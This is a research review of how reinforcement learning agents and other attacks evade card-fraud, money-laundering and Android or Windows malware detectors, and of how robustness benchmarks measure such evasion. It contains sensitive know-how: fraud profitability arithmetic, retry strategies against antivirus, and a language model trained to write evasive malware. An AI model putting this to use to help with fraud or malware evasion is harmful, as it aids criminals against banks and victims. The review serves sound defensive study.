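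But random forests aren't inherently safe. When the agent could set every feature, the forest resisted only for a while. The averages in the first row imply that about 88% of the last 3,000 attempts passed. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) attacked models for approving credit-card applications, using only their decisions, and fooled the random forest 96% of the time, about as often as it fooled the other models.

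On the real card data, the agent's average success rate after 4,000 attempts was between 93% and 96% against the neural network in every setting. Against the random forest, it was 64% to 69% even when the agent controlled only a quarter of the features, compared with about 35% for mimicry. The forest did much worse here than on the simulated payments with hidden aggregates, possibly because the researchers picked the controllable features at random. A random quarter of the columns probably contains some of the signal, while the features a card thief can control might contain hardly any. A thief also couldn't set these columns directly, because each one mixes several original features. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the number of controllable features affects evasion than of how real card fraud would work.

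In the simulation, knowing a feature without being able to change it made almost no difference, because the generator creates customers and terminals independently of each other. On the real data, this knowledge seemed to help slightly, though Lunghi and colleagues want further tests before drawing a conclusion.

### When copying customers works better

Mimicry evades detection more often than the reinforcement learning agent when the attacker controls most of the features and genuine payments are easy to tell from frauds. On the real card data, when the attacker could set every feature, mimicry got 99% of payments past the random forest, compared with 91% for the agent.

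The gap was largest on the second artificial dataset, which has 64 features, eight clusters per class and a wide separation between the classes. When the attacker controlled every feature, mimicry succeeded against the random forest every time and the agent succeeded 53% of the time. A mimicry attack starts inside the region that the detector accepts, but the agent has to find that region by trial and error in 64 dimensions.

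Hiding features reverses this. On the easiest artificial dataset, with only a quarter of the features controllable and half of them hidden, mimicry's success rate against the neural network fell to 2%, while the agent's was 96%. Against the random forest, both attacks succeeded about 3% of the time. The contrast between the two detectors therefore isn't limited to the simulated payments.

Mimicry also works better when the fraudster has few cards. In the first row of the table, a fraudster with 300 cards would get about 258 payments past the random forest by mimicry but only 45 with the agent. However, mimicry needs a sample of genuine payments, and Lunghi and colleagues argue that the agent is at a disadvantage because it starts with no data. Which attack is more realistic depends on whether a thousand genuine payment records are harder to get than a few thousand extra cards.

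### What the attempts cost

Success rates leave out money. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each attempt costs the fraudster *c* and each accepted payment brings in *g*. With a success rate of *s*, the profit from *n* attempts is:

*n*(*sg* − *c*)

The fraudster breaks even when the gain from an accepted payment, *g*, equals the cost of an attempt, *c*, divided by the success rate, *s*. To make a profit, the fraudster needs a gain of more than about 3.6 times the cost at a success rate of 28%, but only about 1.03 times the cost at 97%.

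Learning is most expensive at the beginning. At a success rate of 15%, the first 300 attempts produce 45 accepted payments and 255 blocked ones. In this model, the bank blocks the card along with the payment, so the fraudster loses 255 cards. To break even during this phase alone, the fraudster would need each accepted payment to bring in, on average, almost seven times the cost of an attempt.

With invented prices of €20 per attempt and €100 per accepted payment, the results against the random forest would look like this:

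| Setting | After 300 attempts | After 1,000 | After 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sets every feature | −€1,500 | €17,000 | €220,000 |
| Agent sets no aggregates | €1,200 | €5,000 | €32,000 |
| Mimicry sets no aggregates | €1,800 | €6,000 | €24,000 |

In the realistic setting, the agent eventually earns €8,000 more than the mimic, on 4,000 attempts that cost €80,000. Both attacks would lose money if an accepted payment brought in €70 instead of €100, so a bank doesn't have to block every fraud to make this sort of attack unattractive. But if a fraudster could reuse a card after a successful payment, so that only blocked cards cost anything, the break-even gain at a 28% acceptance rate would fall from 3.6 to about 2.6 times the price of a card.

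The formula wrongly treats the gain and the success rate as independent. FRAUD-RLA's reward is 1 whether the accepted payment is for €1 or €1,000, so the agent has no incentive to avoid tiny purchases. If small amounts pass more easily, it will learn to favour them and achieve a high success rate while stealing very little. An agent rewarded according to the amount stolen would probably succeed less often, but its success rate would be more informative for a bank.

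### The distance from a real bank

The 4,000 attempts all faced the same trained model. If a bank updated its detector daily, a gang that used 100 cards a day would face about 40 versions before finishing. Some weaknesses might persist across all the versions, especially if the features and the type of model stayed the same, but the experiment doesn't test this. A faster gang would face fewer versions, but a real bank may limit how often anyone can try, while the simulated bank sets no limit.

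The agent also gets an immediate and unambiguous answer. Real payments fail for reasons unrelated to fraud, such as a lack of funds, and an accepted payment may still lead the bank to block the card days later. An agent that counted every card still working after an hour as a success would learn from many wrong rewards. Lunghi and colleagues name delayed feedback as a problem for future work. They also name categorical features, such as merchant type, which a bell-shaped distribution over numbers can't represent properly.

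These simplifications help the attacker, but the balanced datasets probably help the bank. Lunghi and colleagues made half of each dataset fraudulent. They say this doesn't directly affect the agent, but it does affect how strict the detector can be. The random forest's precision and recall on the simulated payments (95% and 82%) imply that it flagged about 4% of genuine ones. At that rate, a bank would get far more false alarms than the investigators in the Handbook's example could check. It would have to raise the threshold, which would let more frauds through whether or not the attacker used an agent.

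Real detectors are also harder to model than a single forest or network. They may combine several models with many hand-written rules, and they use signals that the experiments leave out, such as the device used. Whether that makes them more robust depends on which of the extra signals an attacker can fake.

Lunghi and colleagues say that FRAUD-RLA isn't an immediate threat to any real system. They intend it as a tool for testing detectors, and for that purpose the percentages matter less than the difference between two models that looked equally good on ordinary frauds.

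There doesn't seem to be an independent replication, which matters because the contrast rests on one simulator and two simple detectors. Lunghi (2025) presents the attack in a doctoral thesis as one example of a wider family. In a book chapter, Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2026) still write that the research community has largely ignored card fraud.

### Agents that plan several payments

Researchers had tried multi-step versions before FRAUD-RLA. In *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments*, Mead, Lewris and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to act as a fraudster who makes up to five payments on a stolen card. Its reward is based on money rather than on acceptance alone. The card costs $50, an accepted small payment earns $5 and an accepted large one earns $50. The agent chooses whether each payment is small or large based only on how many of each it has already made on that card.

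Because the card costs as much as one large payment brings in, the fraudster needs at least two accepted payments to make a profit. A cautious start can therefore help if it keeps the card usable. Mead and colleagues found that 200 cards were enough to learn the best policy against an unchanging detector, far fewer than the 4,000 in the later experiments. The problem was also far smaller, with 15 possible situations and two choices in each. The detector was weak, with three features and a ROC-AUC of 0.64, although the team built it from a major financial institution's real card payments. Regularly changing the detector's threshold slowed the agent's learning, which makes it a possible defence.

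*Adaptive Stress Testing for Adversarial Learning in a Financial Environment* (El-Awady, 2021) used reinforcement learning to look for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a successful fraud. The target was again simple, a linear model with some business rules. Such a sequence is more useful to a bank than a success rate because it shows which rule to strengthen.

The most developed successor, PaySeqGen, uses inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduced the system and applied it to real fraud on Ant International's payment platform, using records of 26 million payments.

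At each step, the PaySeqGen agent sees the payments so far and how the platform responded to each. A fixed model adapted from the platform's own risk system simulates these responses. The agent then picks the next card, device, amount and waiting time from 64 candidates. Three quarters of the candidates copy the kind of change that real fraudsters made in similar circumstances, and the rest are new combinations. The reward is a weighted sum of habits, such as switching to another card on the same device after a rejection. If real fraudsters show a habit more often than the agent does, training raises that habit's weight, and the agent learns again from the revised reward.

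He and colleagues built this agent to create extra training examples for fraud detectors. They didn't measure how often it could evade a detector or compare it with FRAUD-RLA, which they cite. In a 30-day live test, training with the extra examples raised two production detectors' recall among the riskiest 2% of payments, from 40.7% to 43.9% and from 41.8% to 44.6%. The company credits the change with catching 393 more fraudulent payments and preventing $9,738 in losses, or about $25 per payment. In the offline tests, a graph-based detector gained the most, boosted trees hardly changed, and one sequence model's recall fell by 1.6 percentage points.

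The study also offers some evidence that some real fraudsters adjust to the platform's responses, at least crudely. In one case, somebody tried several cards in quick succession at the same amount and then, after repeated rejections, continued at a lower amount. He and colleagues wrote a rule to detect this pattern and found it in about 4% of the payment sequences that ended in fraud, compared with 0.25% of those that ended in a legitimate payment. A person or a simple script could make this adjustment without reinforcement learning.

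### Launderers, gangs and markets

Money laundering suits a multi-step agent better than card theft does, because the launderer controls a whole network of accounts. In *TransXion*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to disguise laundering networks by adding intermediaries, merging or splitting accounts, and adjusting the amounts and times of transfers. A pre-trained monitor scored each edited network, and the agent learned which sequences of edits made a network harder to detect. A score gives far more guidance than a yes or a no, so the agent had an easier task than a real launderer, who may learn only that the bank has frozen an account. The team used the results to build a benchmark of about 3 million transactions. Detectors did considerably worse on it than on older benchmarks, but it also differs from them in other ways, so the agent's edits may not explain the whole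 drop.

*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models the same contest as a repeated game. Launderers watch which accounts get frozen, infer the regulator's threshold, and respond by splitting transfers, changing their timing, finding new routes or replacing accounts. Each response carries a penalty that grows the further it takes them from how they would prefer to operate. A reward of 1 or 0 omits that penalty. The model favors the launderers in one respect, because it bases their estimate of the threshold on the lowest risk score among the frozen accounts, and an outsider would rarely know the scores.

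Market manipulation shows how much effectiveness an attacker can lose by evading detection. Spoofing means placing orders that create a false impression of supply or demand. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) recounts work by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofer adapted to evade a series of improved detectors but became less effective at moving the market. The detectors therefore limited the manipulation even when they missed the spoofer. A bank might benefit similarly if the only fraudulent payments its detector misses are too small to make stealing a card worthwhile.

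Attackers can also coordinate. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) simulates gangs that disguise many fraudulent accounts or records at once, in cases such as spam reviews and medical insurance fraud. The gangs target graph neural networks, which classify an account partly by its connections. A single model generates all the false records and their links together, without reinforcement learning or feedback between steps. FRAUD-RLA has only one agent, but that agent could equally represent 40 thieves who have 100 cards each and share every result. The gang would learn from all 4,000 attempts, while a thief working alone would use up all 100 cards in the early phase of learning.

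## Reinforcement learning against malware detectors

Malware is the most studied case of evasion by reinforcement learning, in large part because attackers and researchers can both experiment with it more easily than with payment fraud. Malware writers can often install an antivirus product on their own computer and test files against it in private, whereas every wrong guess has consequences for a card thief. Researchers can use large public collections of real malware, while banks rarely release payment data.

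A program also gives an agent far more to change than a payment, which has only a handful of fields. A program has thousands or millions of bytes, and many different files do the same thing when they run. The agent can make one change after another, like moves in a game, but the program must still work afterwards. *MAB-Malware* (Song, Li et al., 2020) points out that changing a single byte can make a file invalid or destroy its malicious function.

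Most of this research targets static classifiers, which analyze a file without running it. These classifiers matter because they can block a malicious program before it runs.

### From a feature vector back to a program

A static classifier works on a list of numbers that other software extracts from the file. In Android research, this feature vector is usually several thousand ones and zeros, each recording whether an app contains a particular item, such as a permission or a web address. An attacker can easily flip entries until the verdict changes, but they then need a working program that produces the new vector, and there may not be one.

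Changing a feature from 0 to 1 means adding something to the app, while changing it from 1 to 0 may mean removing something the malware needs. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) describe this as the inverse mapping problem in *REPLICANT*. Feature extraction discards information, so it can't be reversed to turn a feature vector back into a program.

*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi et al., 2026) uses a small example to show that changes to an app can also have side effects. Suppose removing one feature would lower the app's malware score by 0.5, but the only practical way to remove it adds another feature that raises the score by 0.5. An attacker who looks only at the feature vector would pick this change first and gain nothing.

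The thief in the Milan experiments faced a similar gap, because the bank computed the aggregated features from an account history that the thief couldn't edit. A malware author can edit the whole file but has to keep it working, which is hard to check. An altered file can be valid and still crash when it runs, or it can run and no longer do any harm. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), a survey of attacks on Windows detectors, considers it almost impossible to prove in theory that an attack avoids both problems.

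Researchers therefore have to run the altered programs and watch them, but many haven't. *Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2017) reports that one early attack on Android classifiers succeeded between 50% and 84% of the time without producing any apps. Later studies did produce apps, but Scano and colleagues found that most of these studies checked little more than whether the apps would install or start. Malicious code often runs in the background, so an app can start normally even if the alteration has removed it. Scano and colleagues compared how apps behaved before and after alteration and concluded that earlier work had considerably overestimated its success.

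### Early agents and the bandit

The first reinforcement learning results were modest. Anderson and colleagues let an agent make up to 20 changes to each Windows file and told it only whether a classifier still labeled the file malicious. The agent got 16% of 200 test files past the classifier, compared with 13% for random changes. With so few files, that difference could easily be luck. An agent that also saw the classifier's score got 14% past, possibly because the small immediate rewards led it to favor short-term gains. According to a summary in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026), the team's 2018 follow-up had success rates of 10% to 24%, about two points better than chance. These figures may overstate the agents' success, because when Song and colleagues tested changes from the toolkit that Anderson's team had released, only 93 of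 253 altered files still behaved as before.

Song and colleagues thought earlier agents were trying to learn something too complicated. Those agents looked for the best sequence of changes among an enormous number of possibilities. But most changes hardly depend on one another, and usually only one or two matter. So Song and colleagues treated the task as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Each possible change is like a machine, and the agent has to find the ones that work.

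The agent keeps a probability distribution, called a beta distribution, over each machine's success rate. The distribution has one count for successes and one for failures, both starting at 1. Before each move, the agent draws a random number from every machine's distribution and plays the machine with the highest draw. Suppose one change has worked 30 times out of 100 and another is untried. The untried change could have any success rate, so it gets the higher draw about 70% of the time. If it then fails ten times in a row, it gets the higher draw only about 2% of the time. The agent therefore explores a lot at first and then settles on what works, without a preset schedule.

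MAB-Malware also assigns credit more carefully. After a success, it removes changes one at a time to see which were necessary, and rewards only those. In the 2020 tests, it got 97.7% of files past a research neural network and 74.4% past a research set of boosted trees, but only 32% to 48% past the static scanners of three commercial products. *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate* (2023) puts the highest of these commercial rates at 48.3%.

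Learning contributed less to the commercial results than these numbers suggest. Choosing at random from the same set of changes worked only eight or nine points worse on two of the products, and about equally well on the third. More than 80% of the files that evaded one research model also evaded the other, but less than 7% of them evaded a commercial scanner.

### REPLICANT

REPLICANT, which appeared in August 2026, returns to making changes in sequence but splits the decision between two policies. At each step, a query policy uses the file's current features to choose whether to submit the file to the detector or change it further. If it chooses a change, a modify policy picks one from a fixed list, which contains between 1,739 and 4,804 permitted changes depending on the features used. The detector returns only a label, malicious or benign. The attempt ends when the detector labels the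 file benign or the agent reaches a maximum number of steps, *H*.

Each change costs the agent one point, and so does each submission that the detector catches. An accepted file earns *H* points. Ignoring the discount that such agents apply to later rewards, a success after *m* changes and *q* failed submissions is worth:

*H* − *m* − *q*

If the limit were 50 steps, an agent that succeeded after six changes and two rejections would earn 42 points. Any success earns more than any failure, and quicker successes earn more than slower ones.

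With this reward, the agent could learn to avoid the penalty by never submitting, because the detector catches nearly everything early in training. To prevent this, McFadden and colleagues force a submission at every tenth step of training and don't count its result towards the reward. The agent then observes what happens when it submits, but it can earn the large reward only by choosing to submit.

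REPLICANT trains with PPO, as FRAUD-RLA does, but on a surrogate instead of the real target, which the attacker can query at most 20 times per file. The attacker has no access to the target's training data and may be wrong about which features and type of model the target uses.

To find out how much such mistakes matter, McFadden and colleagues trained seven types of Android malware detector on three sets of features and data from two different years, giving 42 combinations. They used each combination as a surrogate against each of the 42 as a target, for a total of 1,764 pairs. They trained surrogates and targets on separate samples from a collection of 224,965 apps, about a tenth of them malicious. They tested with malware from the year after the target's training data and counted only files that every detector caught before alteration.

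In the table, "matched" means that the surrogate has the same type of model, features and training year as the target.

| Attack | Success, matched | Success, all pairs | Average queries, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| Best earlier Android attack | 77.7% | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| Random choices in REPLICANT's setup | 62.6% | 59.4% | 10.4 |

An agent that picks changes at random (bottom row) still succeeds 59% of the time, so most of the learned agent's success (top row) comes from having a powerful list of changes and 20 tries. Learning adds about 19 points, far more than the two or three points in the work of Anderson and colleagues. The comparison with earlier attacks is harder to judge, because those attacks are normally guided by the target's scores and here had to use the surrogate's. That's fair if the target returns only a label, but it gives little evidence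 about which attack would do better if scores were available.

Detectors became easier to evade as they aged. REPLICANT succeeded 70% of the time on malware from the target detector's training year, 79% on malware from the following year and 95% on malware from three years later. Newer malware probably looks less like the examples the detector learned from, so the detector catches it by a narrower margin and a smaller change is enough to evade detection.

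A more serious doubt is whether the altered apps would work. McFadden and colleagues computed each change's effect on the features in advance and ran the attack on feature vectors. They took the changes from earlier research on real apps and ruled out combinations known to conflict, which is much more realistic than flipping entries at will. But Scano and colleagues found that in attacks using the same general kind of change, the altered apps often failed to build or picked up unplanned features. If that happened to many of REPLICANT's apps, the 78.8% would be too high, though not necessarily by much. With more careful changes, Scano and colleagues roughly halved the number of detections by commercial scanners on VirusTotal, and they confirmed that the apps still behaved as before.

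### Why a policy is worth more than a sample

An attacker with a surrogate could instead rely on ordinary transfer, sending the target a finished file that already fools the surrogate. McFadden and colleagues compared this with running the learned policy against the target, using the same policies, surrogates and permitted changes for both.

| Difference between surrogate and target | Policy succeeds | Finished sample succeeds |
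|---|---|---|
| None (matched) | 96.6% | 59.4% |
| Training year | 96.6% | 59.4% |
| Type of model | 87.4% | 44.7% |
| Features | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| All three | 73.0% | 41.3% |
| Average over all pairs | 78.8% | 43.3% |

Across all pairs of surrogate and target, the policy's success rate was 82% higher, in relative terms, than that of finished samples. A finished sample works only if the surrogate and the target have nearly the same decision boundary, whereas the policy can change a file a little more after a failed attempt and submit it again. The difference was largest against a detector trained by reinforcement learning, whose boundary apparently resembled the others least. When the surrogate differed from that detector in every respect, the policy succeeded 41% of the time and finished samples 4%.

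Even the policy has to be trained on features that affect the target's output. It transferred worst when the surrogate used the smallest feature set (379 features) and the target used one of the larger ones (10,000 or more). Many changes that could have helped evade the target had no effect on the surrogate, so the agent never learned to use them.

But the comparison isn't quite even, because a finished sample gets one submission and the policy gets up to 20. On average the policy takes about three submissions to overtake the sample, so an attacker with only one submission might do better with the sample.

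The policy's larger advantage is that the attacker can reuse it after the first success. Once an antivirus maker gets hold of an evading file, it can block every copy. An attacker who has only that file must start again, but one who has the policy can apply it without retraining, either to the original malware or to malware the agent wasn't trained on. The antivirus maker therefore has to change the detector so that the policy stops working, because blocking files one at a time isn't enough. McFadden and colleagues also used REPLICANT to generate training data for this purpose.

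### What an 8% success rate is worth

In 2025 the security firm Outflank trained a small open language model to write malware, using a commercial malware detector's verdicts as the reward. TMCnet reports that the model's programs got past the detector about 8% of the time, compared with under 1% for the general-purpose models tested. The project took about three months, and Windows Central reports that training cost $1,500 to $1,600.

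Whether 8% is a lot depends on what happens to the other 92%. If each program has an independent 8% chance, the chance that at least one of *n* programs passes is:

1 − 0.92<sup>*n*</sup>

The chance that at least one program passes is 57% for ten programs, 81% for 20 and 95% for 36. An attacker with a private copy of the product can keep trying and use the first program that passes, which takes 12 or 13 attempts on average. For this attacker, the success rate affects only the amount of computing. Even at 1%, they would need about 100 attempts, which is hardly an obstacle if each one takes seconds. People who don't want to set up the products themselves can do the same through criminal services that test files in private.

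An attacker who has to try each program on the victim's own network will fail on the first attempt 92% of the time, and that failure may alert the defenders, who would then be looking for a second attempt.

The formula probably overestimates the chance that an attacker who retries will succeed. Programs written by one model are likely to resemble each other, and a product that recognises their common features will catch them all. An attacker's private copy of the product may also behave differently from the one on the victim's computer, which may have other settings or get extra information from its maker's servers.

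### Research models and commercial products

Commercial products continue to check for malware after the static scan. Core Security's *Black Hat Session* (2025), which announced the Outflank work, describes the task as evading both antivirus and endpoint detection and response, which is software that monitors what programs do while they run. In 2020, Song and colleagues ran a small test of these later checks with 30 altered ransomware files that had passed the static scanners. Two of the three products blocked the files when they ran. The third didn't block them while offline, but detected all of them once it could connect to its maker's cloud service.

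Tests in 2026 showed a wide gap between a research classifier and most commercial engines, even without those layers. Košťál and Jureček ran existing attack programs on tens of thousands of malicious Windows files and kept the best result for each file. Of the files that the 2018 research classifier originally caught, 98% got past it in one collection and 92% in another. Most of the ten leading commercial engines they tested resisted the same attacks fairly well, though one of the attack programs had earlier evaded two commercial products at rates above 90%, according to its developers. Košťál and Jureček didn't check whether the altered files still worked.

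The 2018 classifier is also a poor stand-in for a modern detector. It caught only 42% of the unaltered files in the first collection. A successor trained on files from 2023 and 2024 caught almost 98%, and the attack programs were much less successful against it. Some of the gap between research and commercial results may therefore exist because researchers often attack an old model to compare their results with earlier papers.

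Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, tested 11 real antivirus products, ten of them commercial. Two general-purpose attacks evaded them 9% and 21% of the time on average. Both attacks were developed against surrogate models that agreed with the real products on about 97% of unaltered files. A surrogate can evidently match nearly all of a product's verdicts on unaltered files and still be a poor guide to which changes will alter those verdicts. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the all-or-nothing patterns that many of the products' detections still depend on, and to outsiders seeing only the verdict, which doesn't reveal those patterns.

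A third attack, which Yang and colleagues tailored to each product, succeeded 84% of the time. The products' resistance to general-purpose attacks therefore didn't protect them against an attacker who studied one product closely. All three figures cover only the static scan. A file that passes the scan still has to get past the product's other defences when it runs, and Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many files would.

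## How robustness to evasion is measured

The antivirus products that Yang and colleagues tested mostly resisted general-purpose attacks but not an attack tailored to each product. A company that had tried only general-purpose attacks would have greatly overestimated its product's robustness. A defence is only as good as its performance against the strongest attack that someone with full knowledge of it could design. Researchers call attacks designed with this knowledge adaptive.

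People who build defences have a poor record of testing them like this. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and three colleagues took thirteen defences recently published by other researchers at leading conferences, adapted an attack to each one, and got past them all. Many of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but weak ones. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) cite this work for the broad conclusion that the only reliable defences are those based on adversarial training, which means training a classifier on attack examples with their correct labels. They hold that all other defences fail once the attacker knows about them. Most of the evidence for this comes from images, and it leaves aside defences that come with a mathematical proof of robustness.

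Nobody can run the strongest possible attack, so a test can only put an upper limit on robustness. Suppose a detector catches 100 frauds and an attack gets 20 of them through. The detector's robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under attack, is then at most 80%. Further attacks can only lower this limit. If a second attack gets 15 of the other frauds through, the limit falls to 65%.

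### How far the attacker may go

TabularBench applies this idea to tabular data, meaning records with a fixed set of columns. Its five real datasets cover botnet traffic, loan applications, Windows malware, phishing addresses and the survival of intensive-care patients. Simonetto and colleagues trained more than 200 models of five neural-network types, with and without adversarial training and extra synthetic data. They attacked each model with two combined methods, one that follows gradients and one that repeatedly alters and selects candidates.

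Models that had similar accuracy on ordinary data differed greatly under attack. On the loan data, two networks had accuracies of 68% and 66%, but under attack the first fell to 0% and the second to 54%. Adversarial training raised a third network's robust accuracy from 8% to 70%.

In TabularBench, every malware model kept a robust accuracy of at least 92%, even without a defence, although malware agents easily evaded similar detectors. The likely reason for the difference is the attack budget, the limit on how much an attack may change. TabularBench limits the total distance between the original record and the altered one, and the malware records have 24,222 features. A real malware author can add as much to a file as they like, provided the program still works.

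A robustness figure means little without the attack budget used to measure it. In the phishing results, one adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 92% at the standard budget but 0% at ten times that budget. The same type of network, when also trained on synthetic data, stayed above 40% at the larger budget.

TabularBench also checks whether each altered record obeys the rules of its dataset. For example, the length of a web address can't be less than the length of the site name inside it. An altered record that breaks a rule counts as a failed attack, so an attack that breaks many rules makes the model appear robust. For models trained in the ordinary way, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between robustness to attacks that ignored the rules and robustness to attacks that followed them.

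### The same attack under four protocols

*FraudBench*, which Zeng and colleagues published in August 2026, measures how much this choice matters in finance. It uses four datasets: anonymised card payments, online payments from the IEEE-CIS competition, loans from the American platform Lending Club, and a set of simulated card payments called Sparkov. The models are a small neural network, the boosted-tree model XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities from those two and a logistic regression.

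The main attack uses complete knowledge of the neural network. In each of ten steps, it calculates which small changes would do most to make the network wrong and applies them. Each numerical feature can change in total by at most a tenth of its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread.

Zeng and colleagues ran this attack under four protocols, keeping the data, model, budget and number of steps the same:

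- In protocol A, the attack changes whatever helps, and nobody checks whether the result is a valid record.
- In protocol B, the attack runs exactly as in A. A checker then throws out every record that breaks a rule.
- In protocol C1, the software repairs the record after each of the ten steps, so that the next step starts from the repaired version.
- In protocol C2, the software repairs records in the same way but also freezes the features that a real attacker couldn't change.

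The last two protocols distinguish feasibility, which is whether a record could exist, from mutability, which is whether this particular attacker could produce it.

### A loan that has to add up

The most important rule in the Lending Club data links the monthly instalment to the size of the loan *P*, the monthly interest rate *r* and the number of months *t*:

instalment = *P* × *r*(1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup> / ((1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup> − 1)

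A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month for 36 months has a monthly instalment of about $332. Since 1.01<sup>36</sup> is about 1.431, the instalment is 10,000 × 0.01431 / 0.431.

Suppose smaller loans and lower instalments both reduce the model's estimated risk of default, so the attack changes the loan to $9,500 and the monthly instalment to $310. The model may now approve the application, but the record is impossible because the instalment on a $9,500 loan on these terms is about $316. Protocol A counts the altered record as a success, while Protocol B discards it.

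Protocol C1 replaces the $310 with $316 and continues the attack. If $316 isn't low enough to change the model's decision, later steps can reduce the loan further. The borrower would have to request about $9,330 for the instalment to actually be $310. The filter in protocol B cannot find this application, because it can only accept or reject what the careless attack produced.

Repair alone still allows some unrealistic attacks. The software could cut the interest rate to 0.9% and recalculate the instalment as $326. The numbers would agree, but borrowers can't choose their own interest rate. Protocol C2 rules out such changes with a list of frozen features. A borrower can alter the amount requested, the stated income or the purpose of the loan, but not credit bureau records or the platform's internal data.

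The payment datasets need a different repair. Software usually stores a category such as card type as a row of 0s with a single 1, so a Visa payment has a 1 under "Visa" and a 0 under "Mastercard". An attack that treats these as ordinary numbers may produce a card that is 0.9 Visa and 0.1 Mastercard. The repair sets the largest value to 1 and the rest to 0.

With a budget of 0.1, this repair always restores the original card type, because the attack can't push the 1 below 0.9 or a 0 above 0.1. The simulated attacker therefore can't switch categories, although a real thief can easily use a different kind of card. On the payment data, the benchmark probably underestimates what such a thief could do.

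### From four valid attacks to 2,832

The table shows how many altered records changed the neural network's prediction while satisfying every rule. The counts are averages over three runs, so they include fractions.

| Dataset | A: no rules | B: filtered afterwards | C1: repaired | C2: repaired, with frozen features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0 | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
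| Sparkov | 0 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

An attacker who built the instalment formula into the attack could produce about 560 times as many valid records. A lender that relied on protocol B would miss this and conclude that its model was at almost no risk.

Freezing features helped the attacker on the Lending Club data because it stopped the attack from breaking rules that the repair didn't cover, such as the rule that a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts. The share of changed predictions that came from valid records was 73% under C1 and 100% under C2, where the features were frozen. The attacker evidently didn't need the frozen features to fool the model, since the 2,071 valid records under C1 imply about 2,830 changed predictions in total, almost exactly as many as under C2.

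On IEEE-CIS, the same calculation gives about 198 changed predictions under C1 but only four under C2. The frozen features were the important ones here, as were the hidden aggregates that protected the random forest from FRAUD-RLA. A bank can't infer from one dataset whether limiting the attacker will help on another.

Zeng and colleagues count any changed prediction as flipped, so their counts include good loans that the model starts to reject, a change no borrower would want.

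PR-AUC alone would have given a very different impression. Under protocol A, the neural network's PR-AUC on Sparkov fell from 0.626 to 0.005, yet none of the altered records that changed a prediction was valid. Under protocol B, it was again 0.626 because the checker had removed every attack. Under C2, it fell moderately to 0.501, which is probably the most useful of the three figures.

On the Lending Club data, by contrast, PR-AUC was 0.308 without an attack and 0.105 under each of A, C1 and C2. A fifth of these loans are bad, so ranking them at random would give a score of about 0.20. A score of 0.105 is about the lowest possible on this data, so the attack had pushed nearly all the bad loans below nearly all the good ones.

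Zeng and colleagues recommend publishing five numbers together: PR-AUC with and without the attack, the share of altered records that are valid, the count of valid ones that change a prediction, and the share of changed predictions that come from valid records.

### Choosing the wrong model

The choice of protocol can also change which model a bank would pick. Gradient attacks don't work on boosted trees, whose output moves in jumps, so Zeng and colleagues compared the three models using Square Attack. This black-box method makes random changes and keeps those that move the model's score in the right direction. The PR-AUCs on IEEE-CIS were:

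| Model | A: no rules | B: filtered afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.109 | 0.432 |
| Ensemble | 0.063 | 0.516 |
| XGBoost | 0.037 | 0.548 |

The protocol changed which model came first only on the Lending Club data. There, XGBoost came first under protocol A and the ensemble came first under protocol B, though only by 0.367 to 0.360. XGBoost came first under both protocols on the other two datasets.

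A bank can't use either column to decide which model to buy. Protocol A measures resistance to records most of which couldn't exist. Protocol B removes so many of the attacks that it is close to a test on ordinary data. The neural network, for example, scores 0.432 after filtering and 0.433 without any attack. A bank would need to compare all three models under C2, but Zeng and colleagues didn't run Square Attack under that protocol. The reversal is good evidence that bad tests can mislead, but it doesn't show whether trees or neural networks resist realistic attacks better.

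The robustness figures for trees depend heavily on which black-box attack is used. On the anonymised card payments, XGBoost seemed almost unaffected by Square Attack, with a PR-AUC of 0.774, but its PR-AUC was 0.002 under a second attack, HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump uses only the model's decisions and was too slow to run on everything. The two attacks may not be comparable, because HopSkipJump in its usual form looks for the smallest change that works and doesn't stop at a fixed limit.

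### Adversarial training against clipping

FraudBench also compares defences. Its input validation is clipping, which moves any numerical value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit before the model processes it. The table gives PR-AUC under attack, using protocol C2 for every dataset except the anonymised payments, which use protocol A because they have no meaningful rules to enforce.

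| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| Anonymised card payments | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training did best on all three datasets with rules. On the Lending Club data, the defended network scored slightly higher under attack than the undefended one did without an attack (0.316 against 0.308). This is encouraging but may overstate the network's robustness, because Zeng and colleagues trained it on examples from the same kind of attack, with the same size of change, as they used to test it. The test attack was adaptive in one important sense, since it had access to the defended network's parameters, but a different method might still find weaknesses that the training missed. The defence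 table also gives no scores without an attack, so it doesn't show how much the defence worsens detection of ordinary frauds.

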